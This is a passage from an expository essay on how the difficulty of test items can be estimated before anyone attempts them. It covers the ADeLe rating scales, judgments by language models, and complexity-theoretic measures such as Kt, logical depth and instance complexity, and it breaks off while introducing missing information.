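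## Can difficulty be judged from the item before anyone answers it?

Failure rates and working times depend on somebody attempting the item, so they do not help with a newly written question or one that nobody can finish. Judging difficulty from the item itself would avoid both problems. Human experts do this poorly when they rely on their own impressions. A detailed rubric, a program trained on items of known difficulty, or a language model acting as the judge might do better.

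### Eighteen scales instead of one

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) breaks difficulty down into separate demands. Its system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates an item's demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life.

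The other two scales, volume and atypicality, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more skill. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A solver who gets 98% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, although no single sum is harder. Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a program computes this number from the options without a rubric.

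One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is the Sally-Anne task from developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The task might rate 4 on understanding other minds, because the solver must track Sally's false belief, and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about how several overlapping categories contain one another might rate 4 on logical reasoning and 0 on understanding minds. On a single difficulty scale, both items could get the same score, even though a solver might find one trivial and the other impossible.

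### What a level means

Each rubric describes its levels in words and gives three example items for every level. Zhou and colleagues wanted a 3 on one scale to be comparable to a 3 on another. They started with the knowledge scales, where the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on how many people reach each stage, they arrived at the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, and they then extended it to all the scales. Under this rule, nearly everyone should manage level 1, about one person in ten level 2, and about one in ten thousand level 5.

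Nobody has tested this rule on a sample of people. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's co-authors, lists better calibration against human populations as future work. Some of the paper's examples also contradict the rule. The paper places the Sally-Anne task at level 4, which only one person in a thousand should solve, yet most children pass it by the time they start school. Zhou and colleagues also equate a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly with level 1, although the rule would put it at level 2. It is safer to read the levels as ordered descriptions than as population statistics.

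They also call the scales ratio scales, meaning that level 4 represents twice the demand of level 2. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of thumb, because if each level is ten times as selective as the one below, level 4 is a hundred times as selective as level 2. "Twice" might be right under another definition of demand, but the paper doesn't measure any quantity that doubles.

The scales have an important advantage over item response theory (IRT), where an item's difficulty depends on which solvers answered it. The ADeLe Team argues that this dependence is especially awkward for AI because the population of models changes every few months. An item's ADeLe rating stays the same when new models appear. However, the rule of thumb refers to a population, and Zhou and colleagues don't say whether "one person in a thousand" is out of all adults, all students or everyone alive.

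### How GPT-4o rated 16,108 items

Zhou and colleagues collected items from 20 benchmarks, most of which appeared at AI conferences in 2024. They chose benchmarks on which the best models of the time scored below 75%, and took up to 500 items from each task. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, check whether each item was ambiguous or subjective and whether its official answer was correct. They removed items that got the worst rating on any of these points, about 16% of the total.

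A researcher reviewed 50 of the items whose official answers GPT-4o had rejected, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. The filter therefore removed some real label errors, but it may also have favoured GPT-4o, one of the models Zhou and colleagues later tested. GPT-4o is most likely to reject official answers that differ from its own, and it would have been marked wrong on those items.

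After further cleaning, 16,108 items remained. For each item and each scale, GPT-4o received the full rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. A person typically needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so human raters would have needed at least 2,900 hours for the whole set.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items per scale, 900 in all, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more until they agreed, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones. The index averaged 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus, and 0.83 among the people before their discussion.

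Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good, but the index is lenient. Two raters one level apart on a six-level scale still score 0.83, so an average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o matched the consensus on only one item in five and was one level off on the others. The human ratings were also imperfect, since the raters reported tiredness and some items were beyond their expertise, which is a particular problem at the top levels.

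### From demands to a model's abilities

Once the items have ratings, an evaluator can derive a model's ability on each scale from its success rate at each level. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and knowledge of the natural sciences. At each level of natural science demand, they kept only items whose other demands were no higher, which left about 3,800 items in all. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and took the level where the curve crosses 50%, which was 4.3, as the model's ability. Eighteen such numbers make up an ability profile.

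Ability depends less than a score does on the mix of items. Llama averaged 62% on those 3,800 items. Adding hundreds of copies of every level 5 item would lower that average to below 40%, but it would not change Llama's success rate at each level or its ability.

The method doesn't fully separate one ability from another, though. In the natural-science analysis, a level 2 item can have no other demand above 2, while a level 5 item can have several demands of 5. Items therefore tend to become harder in other ways as the natural-science level rises, and a model may fail the highest-level items because of their logic or length rather than the science. Some scales also have few items, such as the one for understanding other minds, which had only about 300.

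Ability estimates above 5 are even more speculative. The best models solved many level 5 items, so their curves cross 50% beyond the last level with any data. Zhou and colleagues complete the curve by adding an artificial point at level 20, with a success rate of zero and half the weight in the fit. The estimate for a very strong model therefore depends heavily on that choice, much as METR's longest time horizons depend on the shape of its curve.

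The same ceiling affects items that nobody has solved. A judge can rate such an item on the rubric, whereas IRT can't give it a finite best estimate. But a difficult graduate exam question and a famous open problem in mathematics could both get 5+. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second rubric to divide everything at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10. This rubric would need judges who can tell these levels apart without being able to solve the items.

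### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings describe real demands, they should help predict which items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision rules, to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text. One was a small language model fine-tuned for the task, and the other used averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of *General Scales*, they also tried a single GPT-4o rating of the question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

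The table gives the discrimination of each set of predictions, on the same scale as for models' confidence (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). Each figure is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Information used for the prediction | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
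| Question text, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions based on the ADeLe ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more accurate there, with a calibration error of about 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

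The single overall rating did surprisingly well. It was clearly worse than ADeLe on known tasks, but on new benchmarks it trailed by only 0.05 and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The eighteen scales evidently add information, though perhaps less than one would expect from so many. Part of their success also has little to do with mental abilities, since a random forest that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability reached 0.74 on known tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

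The predictions were also better for some models than others. On new benchmarks, they still reached 0.83 for GPT-4o but fell to 0.71 for o1, a stronger OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If they are right, the method will work less well on today's models until someone adds harder items. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it developed the first version.

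Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a research summary from one of the institutions involved, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. This appears to be the 0.88 that the ADeLe ratings scored for GPT-4o, but that score is not an accuracy and comes from new items in known tasks. On new tasks, the ratings scored 0.85 for GPT-4o.

### Combining the demands

To get one difficulty value per item, an evaluator has to combine the 18 ratings, and the right combination depends on the solver. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile can explain a failure on this item because the model falls two levels short on the second scale. A model with an ability of 5 on that scale would meet the demand.

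The supplement describes a simple way to turn these gaps into a prediction, starting with the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand))) for each scale. In the example, this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the outcome depends only on the scale with the lowest figure, the model has a 12% chance of success. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the ordinary average of 67% may be closer. The geometric mean, which gives low values more influence, is 52%. Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average on the real data. A compromise between the geometric mean and the ordinary average ranked solved items above failed ones most reliably, but it scored 0.76 on the measure in the table, well below the random forest's 0.84.

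The random forest learns the combination separately for each model, from that model's results on other items. Judges can rate an item's demands before anyone answers it, but accurately forecasting a particular model's performance from those ratings still requires that model's past results. This is acceptable for predicting performance, but an evaluator scoring a test should keep the demand ratings separate from the forecast, because using the forecast as the item's difficulty would be circular.

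### Is an AI annotator independent of the models it helps to test?

GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test, which resembles a model rating the difficulty of its own exam but differs in two important ways. All 15 models are tested against the same ratings, so the division into easy and hard items is the same for every model. The prompt also asks what the item demands, not whether GPT-4o expects to solve it. A model can sometimes judge demands without being able to meet them. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that judging how hard a working web page would be to build is often easier than building it.

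If GPT-4o overlooks a catch in a question, it may both rate the demand too low and give the wrong answer. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the correlation between GPT-4o's disagreement with the human consensus and its failures on the items that people had also rated. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, and they conclude that the two are mostly unrelated.

That average understates the correlations on individual scales, because positive and negative values cancel out. They range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for knowledge of applied sciences. With 50 items per scale, chance should produce a correlation beyond about ±0.28 on roughly one scale in 18, but five scales exceed that threshold. GPT-4o's rating errors may therefore be related to its failures on some scales, with the direction varying by scale.

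Zhou and colleagues obtained better evidence by repeating the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, which agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o had (0.83). GPT-4o's ratings predicted GPT-4o's failures only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's ratings did (0.882 compared with 0.876). The gap should have been much larger if GPT-4o's ratings reflected its own peculiar weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, agreed less well with people (0.74), and its ratings were somewhat less useful for prediction.

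A weakness specific to GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to matter much, but language models could still share blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so two annotators may overlook the same hidden difficulty in an item. Only the human check addresses this, and it covers 900 of almost 290,000 ratings. An evaluator can at least avoid the most obvious conflict by choosing an annotator that isn't taking the test, and can have people rate a sample of items from each new benchmark.

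### Predictors that learn from past solvers

A trained predictor learns what makes an item hard from items whose difficulty is already known, whereas a rubric states it in advance. *When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed et al., 2022) fits standard regression models that predict an item's IRT difficulty from its features. The models need only the features of a new item, so nobody has to answer the item first.

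But the predictor is trained on difficulties calculated from past solvers' answers to old items, so it inherits whatever is peculiar to those solvers. If they were weak at arithmetic, it will learn that long sums are hard and keep rating them as hard after a new generation of models has mastered them. Label errors carry over too, because the predictor may learn to associate a mislabelled item's topic or wording with difficulty.

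A predictor of this kind also depends on new items resembling the old ones. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a program based on word embeddings learned from past answers in the same way, though it predicted success rather than IRT difficulty. It scored 0.81 on known tasks but 0.48 on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the score fell to 0.40, meaning the program tended to give higher chances of success to the items GPT-4o failed than to those it passed. It had presumably learned which wording went with success in the old benchmarks, and the pattern was reversed in the new ones.

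Trained predictors are therefore most useful for adding items to an established test, where the new items resemble the old ones and the intended solvers resemble those in the table. Testing a sample of the new items on real solvers would show whether the predictions are still accurate.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Another approach is to ask a language model which of two items is harder. A method called LLM compare, published in December 2025, repeats this for many pairs and converts the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If items i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance that the judge calls i harder is

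P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the solver. Suppose the judge calls item A harder than item B in eight of ten comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, and the gap between the two items' scores is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the judge calls B harder than C in six of ten comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. The two gaps together imply odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance, that the judge would call A harder than C, even though it never compared them. With many items, a computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

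LLM compare needs neither solvers nor official answers, so it can place an unsolved problem on the same scale as solved ones, and a wrong answer key can't distort the result. Its scale also has no fixed top level, unlike ADeLe's, which stops at 5+. But the scores have no natural zero, and an item judged harder in every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, for the same reason that IRT can't place an item that everyone fails.

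The method's scores reportedly have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty annotations. This is good evidence that a language model can reproduce people's judgments of difficulty. It is weaker evidence about difficulty itself, because people's judgments often differ from test-takers' results, as Benton found with GCSE papers. A wide range of difficulty among the items may also have raised the correlation. Repeating the comparisons reduces random inconsistency but does not correct a consistent mistake, such as judging long questions to be hard.

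### Why language models misjudge difficulty for people

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* is a tougher test because it compares models' estimates with how difficult exam items were for real students. More than 20 models rated items in subjects including medicine and mathematics, and most of the correlations were below 0.5. GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study, reached only 0.34, and the best combination of models reached about 0.66. That combination did somewhat better than the experts' pooled comparisons of GCSE items, though on different items.

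LLM compare's 0.80 doesn't necessarily conflict with these much lower figures, because it measures agreement with human judgments, while they measure agreement with students' results. A model can learn from textbooks and competition archives which problems people call advanced without learning where students lose marks.

Strong models tend to underestimate difficulty for people because they rarely get stuck where people do, which resembles the expert blind spot. To produce such low correlations, the models must underestimate some items far more than others, because a model that rated every item 20 percentage points easier than it is would still rank the items perfectly.

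Zeinfeld and colleagues gave chatbots a chemistry test. The chatbots did far better than students on the question about the conservation of matter, so a model that judges difficulty by how easily it finds the answer would underestimate how hard that question is for students. It might overestimate the difficulty of the question about gas volumes, where the students did better.

A stronger model also makes fewer errors that could be used to estimate difficulty. If it solves 49 of the 50 questions on an exam, its results don't show which of those 49 are harder for students. Self-assessment can't replace this missing evidence, because the models' ratings barely predicted the models' own errors either.

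### Simulated students

One possible remedy is to have a model play weaker students. The researcher describes a student's level, has the model answer as that student would, and repeats this for many imaginary students. The share of wrong answers to each item estimates its difficulty, and IRT can place the items on a scale. In principle, this replaces a trial with hundreds of real students.

To simulate a weak student realistically, a model that can answer the questions correctly has to miss the ones that student would miss. This requires predicting which questions those are, which is what the researcher was trying to find out. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that models had trouble imitating students' limitations even when the prompt specified a level of proficiency. Simulated students also tend to be too similar to each other, according to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human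 Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*.

Weak models make real mistakes, so they don't need to simulate them. Using several models of different strengths can also reveal differences in difficulty among items that one strong model would always solve. But Bao and colleagues found modest correlations between models' failure rates and human-derived labels, which suggests that models' mistakes may differ from people's.

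Pairwise comparison should help when a model orders items by difficulty roughly correctly but gives them inconsistent numerical ratings. It can't correct an order that is wrong because the model lacks information about what students find confusing.

Past students' results can supply some of the missing information. Lugoloobi and Russell's probes predicted the difficulty of new competition problems well, so models evidently represent features related to difficulty for people, even if they use those features poorly when rating difficulty. But the probes first had to be trained on problems with known human results, just as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' predictors need a table of past answers.

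## Can a single problem be hard in a mathematical sense?

The methods described so far all depend on people or models as solvers, judges or sources of training data. A purely mathematical definition of difficulty would need neither. Complexity theory, the computer science theory of how hard problems are, classifies infinite families of problems, not single problems. For example, it classifies the task of factoring whole numbers into primes by how fast the work grows as the numbers get longer.

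A single problem has a fixed size, so there is no growth in running time to measure. Suppose the task is to find the smaller prime factor of N, the product of two randomly chosen 300-digit primes. No published method could do this on existing computers in a reasonable time. But a program that already contains the answer can print it at once. If difficulty were the running time of the fastest program that solves the problem, factoring N would be trivial, and so would factoring any other single number. Storing answers doesn't solve the general problem of factoring, because no finite program can hold the factors of infinitely many numbers.

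Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, call the possibility of "patching algorithms by finite tables" the main difficulty in defining hardness for one instance. An earlier concept, the complexity core, is a collection of items such that every correct algorithm is slow on all but finitely many of them. It doesn't overcome the difficulty, because any single item can be one of the exceptions.

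### Program length and running time

A stored answer takes up space, so one remedy is to count a program's length against it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), this is the best compression that any computable method can achieve, up to an additive constant. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program computes them, whereas the shortest program for a million random digits is about as long as the digits themselves.

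The Kolmogorov complexity of a test item is the length of the shortest program that receives the question and produces the answer. Suppose the question asks for the smaller prime factor of N, a product of two primes, and that factor has 300 digits. A program that stores the factor and prints it takes about 1,000 bits. A program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until something divides the input might need only 300 bits, so N would score at most 300. Even numbers would also score at most 300, because the same program finds their smallest prime factor, and it does so in one step. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate the two cases because it ignores running time, which is what makes N hard to factor.

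Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the running time:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps).

The table applies it to three programs that factor N. The lengths, and the speed of the fast method, are rough figures for illustration.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the stored answer | 1,000 | 2^10 | 1,010 |
| Try every possible factor | 300 | 2^1000 | 1,300 |
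| Fast factoring method | 20,000 | 2^110 | 20,110 |

N's Kt is therefore at most 1,010. Storing the answer still gives the lowest score, but the answer's length now counts toward it. An even number scores only a few bits, because its stored answer is "2".

One extra bit of program adds as much to Kt as a doubling of the running time. This makes sense for a solver that has to find the program by trial and error, since each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, states that searching through candidate answers in order of increasing Kt is, within a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. That factor can be enormous. Trying programs in order of length would reach the 20,000-bit factoring method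 only after about 2^20,000 others.

Kt gives a lower limit on the work a single item requires. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, proves this for programs that look for proofs of logical formulas. A program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is never less than the formula's score. By the same reasoning, if N's Kt were exactly 1,010, a 100-bit program would need at least 2^910 steps to factor N. The limit does not constrain the 20,000-bit method, because that method's length alone exceeds 1,010. A language model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is a program of 16 billion bits, so no ordinary test item has a Kt high enough to constrain it.

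Kt can also be low for hard questions with short answers. Suppose the question is whether the smaller prime factor of N ends in a 3. Nobody knows how to find out without factoring N, but the stored answer is just "yes" or "no", so Kt falls to a few bits. Krajíček avoids this by requiring a full proof, so that storing the answer means storing the proof, but most test questions ask for much less than that.

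### Logical depth and instance complexity

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988 to measure how much computation an object requires. He explains it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object has a depth of at least d steps if every program that produces it in fewer steps can be compressed by at least s bits, where s is a threshold. A program may be long, provided it is not longer than it needs to be.

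The smaller prime of N is shallow by itself. It is a random prime, so the program that prints it is fast and barely compressible. But Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another, and the prime may be deep relative to N. Given N, the 300-bit search would find the same digits as the 1,000-bit program that prints the prime, so the printing program is compressible by about 700 bits. With a threshold of 100 bits, the definition excludes the printing program but keeps the fast factoring method, because that method's code has little redundancy. The prime's depth relative to N is then at most 2^110 steps, and much less only if somebody finds a better method.

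Logical depth is closer to the everyday meaning of a hard problem than Kt is, but it depends on the threshold. At 800 bits the stored answer is allowed again, and the depth falls to about a thousand steps. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that there is a sequence of strings for which raising the threshold by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

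Ko and colleagues propose instance complexity, which applies to yes-or-no questions. It is the length of the shortest program that answers the item correctly, keeps to a fixed time limit on every input, and answers no other item incorrectly, though it may output "don't know" for those. Suppose again that the question is whether a number's smallest prime factor ends in a 3. A program that always outputs "yes" doesn't qualify, because it is wrong about other numbers. One that outputs "yes" for N and "don't know" for everything else qualifies, but it must contain a description of N, which takes about 2,000 bits.

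Instance complexity therefore allows a program to store the answer, but it counts the length of the question too, so a one-word answer has no unfair advantage. For an even number, a tiny program is enough. It outputs "no" if the input is even and "don't know" otherwise. Ko and colleagues call an item intrinsically hard if no qualifying program is much shorter than one that stores the item.

By that standard, N is not intrinsically hard. A program can store only the smaller prime, then check that it divides the input and that the quotient is a larger prime. Computers can do both checks quickly even for numbers of this size. This program makes no mistakes and needs little more than 1,000 bits, about half the length of N. If the time limit allowed a search through all possible factors, 300 bits would be enough.

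Single problems can be hard in a precise sense, though not every hard family has to contain them. Ko and colleagues conjectured that if no program can decide a problem family within the time limit, the family contains infinitely many intrinsically hard problems. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved a version of this for the hardest families that computers can solve in exponential time. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, refuted it for some families that no program can decide completely.

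Instance complexity is of limited use for comparing test items. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan show in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* that almost every instance of almost every problem in exponential time has close to the maximum instance complexity. Since that maximum depends on the length of the item's description, the measure would rank most such items by little more than their length.

### Uncomputability and the choice of language

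No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that 300 bits is the minimum for N requires showing that no shorter program produces the answer. However long we wait, some shorter programs will still be running, and no method can always tell whether such a program will eventually stop (the halting problem). The same problem limits what can be proved about logical depth. Bennett notes that exponential effort can prove that an object is deep, but no amount of effort can prove that one is shallow.

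Kt is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out. The stored answer gives N a score of 1,010, so a program still running after 2^1010 steps can't improve on it. The calculation must therefore end, but it would take far longer than factoring N. Ko and colleagues thought instance complexity was probably uncomputable but had no proof. They show how to approximate it when some program can decide the whole family.

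All these measures also depend on a programming language. For the first two, switching languages changes every score by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in the other with a translator in front of it. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of a Python interpreter written in C++. The constant hardly matters in a theory of infinite families of problems, where scores grow without limit, but it can be larger than the score of a single test item.

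Suppose a language has a built-in command for factoring that takes 10 bits to write. The fast method's total is now 10 + 110 = 120, so N's Kt drops from about 1,010 to 120. A different problem with a Kt of 500 in both languages would be easier than N in the language without the command and harder than N in the language with it. A solver's education has much the same effect as a built-in command. An uncomputable ideal can still be a useful guide, but if changing the language reverses the order of two items, the result still depends on the judge's choices.

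### Letter series

Test designers can reduce these problems by using very simple items and a small language chosen in advance. José Hernández-Orallo did this in his C-test (2000), which asks people to continue series of letters. In the series a, d, g, j, each letter is three places after the last, so the answer is m. The series a, z, b, y, c combines one sequence running forwards with another running backwards, so the answer is x. The second series needs a longer program than the first. Hernández-Orallo generated series of known complexity, based on Kt, and found that people solved fewer of the more complex ones.

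The test avoids the stored-answer problem because the program has to generate the whole series, and storing a long series takes more space than storing its rule. Unlike experts' ratings, the complexity is calculated, and the calculation needs no results from test-takers. But a more complex series also strains memory and attention more, so the result doesn't show that program length itself makes a series hard. A simple count of the rules in each series might predict people's scores nearly as well. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a later report on tests meant for both people and AI, also uses Kt.

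### Six ways to sort eight objects

Jacob Feldman (2000) applied a similar idea to learning. He proposed that a category is harder to learn when the shortest logical formula describing it is longer. His measure, Boolean complexity, counts the features in that formula, including repeats, so "small and light, or large and dark" has a complexity of four.

The standard test of such theories is an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961). It uses eight objects that differ in three features, such as size (small or large), shade (light or dark) and shape (circle or triangle). The experimenter divides them into two groups of four, and participants learn from feedback which group each object belongs to. There are only six types of division, if those that differ only by swapping features or labels count as the same. The table gives one group for each type, the number of features in the shortest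 formula, and two scores from *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014).

| Type | Objects in the group | Shortest formula | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small objects | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| II | Small light objects and large dark ones | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| III | Small circles and light triangles | 4 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
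| IV | Objects with at least two of: small, light, circle | 5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | Small objects except the dark triangle, plus the large dark triangle | 6 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | Objects with none or exactly two of: large, dark, triangle | 10 | 3 | 3 |

In the classic result, adults learn type I fastest and type VI slowest, with type II slightly ahead of the other three. Formula length gives nearly the same order. It doesn't separate type II from type III, and it separates types III to V, which people learn about equally fast. (Feldman found short formulas with simplification rules that may miss the very shortest, so his own counts can be higher.)

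However, this order applies only to adults who see features that are easy to tell apart. It changes in other cases, even though the categories and their shortest formulas stay the same. When the features are brightness, saturation and hue, which people find hard to separate, type II becomes the second hardest of the six. Four rhesus monkeys also found type II harder than types III to V on average. Children aged three, five and eight, who attempted only the first four types, did worst on type II. Pape and colleagues report that, even among adults, later research found an advantage for type II only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules.

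Pape and colleagues tried to explain both orders with a single measure based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. They calculate how uncertain an object's group is when the learner knows none, one, two or all three of its features, then add the four figures. In type II, the uncertainty is 1 bit when the learner knows no features or only one. When the learner knows two, it falls to zero if they are size and shade, and otherwise stays at 1 bit. When the learner knows all three, it is zero.

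A learner who can concentrate on the most useful features therefore has a total of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. For a learner who can't choose, the third term is the average of the three pairs, 0.67, so the total is 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 2.67. The version with the lower total ranks type II as easier than types III to V, as in the classic experiment, and accounts for 83% of the variation in average error rates in a study of adults with separable features. The averaged version ranks type II as harder than those types, and accounts for 97% of the variation in a study with features that are hard to separate.

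Those fits are impressive, but each is based on only six points, and Pape and colleagues already knew both orders when they designed the measure. A better test used other categories that adults had learned. For groups of four objects with four features each, the version based on the best features had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's results, versus 0.79 for Boolean complexity. For groups of only two objects, both measures had a correlation of 0.80. Nobody had yet tried the averaging version on categories beyond the original six.

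Even if both versions are right, an evaluator has to know which kind of learner is taking the test before choosing one. In that case, Types II and IV have no fixed order of difficulty, although nothing about the objects is vague or hidden.

### Random logic puzzles

Computer scientists usually measure the hardness of larger logic puzzles by how long solving programs take. A satisfiability puzzle has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition or to show that none exist. A couple seating forty wedding guests could write their problem in this form.

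Suppose a computer generates such conditions at random, each with three different variables. Each condition rules out one in eight of all assignments, since it fails only when all three of its parts fail. With 100 variables and 200 conditions, about 2^61 of the 2^100 assignments satisfy every condition on average, so a program can usually find one quickly. With 1,000 conditions, almost certainly none do, and the search tends to reach contradictions early. Running times typically peak in between, near 4.3 conditions per variable, where about half of the puzzles have a solution.

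This is a rare case in which a simple count, made before anyone attempts the items, predicts where the hard ones are. But the ratio describes an average, so two puzzles with the same ratio can take very different amounts of time. It also applies only to randomly generated puzzles, because puzzles written by people have structure that can make them much easier or harder than the ratio predicts.

A solver's running time depends on its method, too. Krajíček points out that when a program searches for a solution and fails, the record of its search is a proof that none exists. If every proof of a certain kind must be long, every solver whose search records are proofs of that kind must be slow. Such a bound is stronger evidence of difficulty than timing a few programs, because it covers solvers nobody has written yet.

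A problem can be hard for some solvers without being hard for all of them. The pigeonhole formula states, for example, that six pigeons cannot fit into five holes with at most one pigeon in each. As the number of pigeons grows, proofs of the formula become extremely long in resolution, a proof system that many solvers in effect use. A slightly richer system has short proofs, and a person can see the answer by counting. Krajíček describes a program that recognises pigeonhole formulas, prints a known proof, and otherwise works like an ordinary solver. In theory this program beats the ordinary solver, but only because it stores the answer to a whole family of formulas, just as a program could store the answer to a single problem.

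### Questions in ordinary language

In each of these successes, the designer chose a small set of symbols and rules that every solver knew. Ordinary questions don't come with such a set. "What is the capital of Australia?" requires no computation, so its Kt is roughly the number of bits needed to store "Canberra". By this measure, a question whose answer is "Rome" is easier than one whose answer is "Antananarivo", even for someone who lives in Madagascar. A four-option multiple-choice question scores only about two bits, plus those needed for a print command, whether it concerns spelling or quantum physics.

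Instance complexity would avoid the shortcut of a program that just prints the letter of the right option, but it requires a correct answer for every other possible item. Mathematicians can define the set of all numbers whose smallest prime factor ends in a 3, but nobody can define the set of all true answers to English questions, many of which are ambiguous or depend on opinion.

The choice of language is also a much bigger problem here than with letter series. To apply any of these measures, an evaluator has to decide which facts and skills are built in. Most questions of fact need only a very short program if the language contains an encyclopedia, but without one, even a simple question about Australia may require a long program. Measures for observers with limited computation make such choices explicit, but their results hold only for the chosen observers.

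Mathematical measures are more promising for ordinary questions that contain a formal problem. An evaluator can translate a word problem about train times or a seating plan into equations or logical conditions, then count the steps or run a solver. Cui and colleagues found that problems with several dependent steps are harder for language models, which suggests that such counts are related to difficulty. But the translation is often part of the difficulty, and a count of symbols can mislead as the expert blind spot does.

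The same step also takes different solvers different amounts of effort, as arithmetic did in Wang and colleagues' puzzles. A count of steps that matches difficulty for people may therefore rank the kinds of puzzle in the wrong order for models. A formal count can reasonably rank variants of one kind of problem, such as sums with three, six or twelve steps. To place a sum, a riddle and a history question on the same scale, an evaluator still has to choose how much weight to give each operation and each piece of knowledge.

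## How does missing information differ from computational difficulty?

Counting the steps to an answer makes sense only if the question determines an answer. Information is missing if even unlimited computation on the available information wouldn't settle the answer. If computation would settle it, but only after a very long calculation, the difficulty is computational.

We have to fix the computer's program before anyone picks the item, or a program with a stored answer would make every item pass.

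### A coin toss and two ciphers

The question "Will this coin land heads tomorrow?" contains no information about the toss, so even a computer with unlimited processing power can only put the chance of heads at 50%.

A message encrypted with a one-time pad fails it too. The sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by a separate random amount and never uses the same list of shifts again. Suppose a spy intercepts the letters QFM. A computer can try all 17,576 combinations of shifts, but it will get every three-letter string exactly once, including YES, CAT and DOG. The intercepted letters are no evidence for one of these messages over another.

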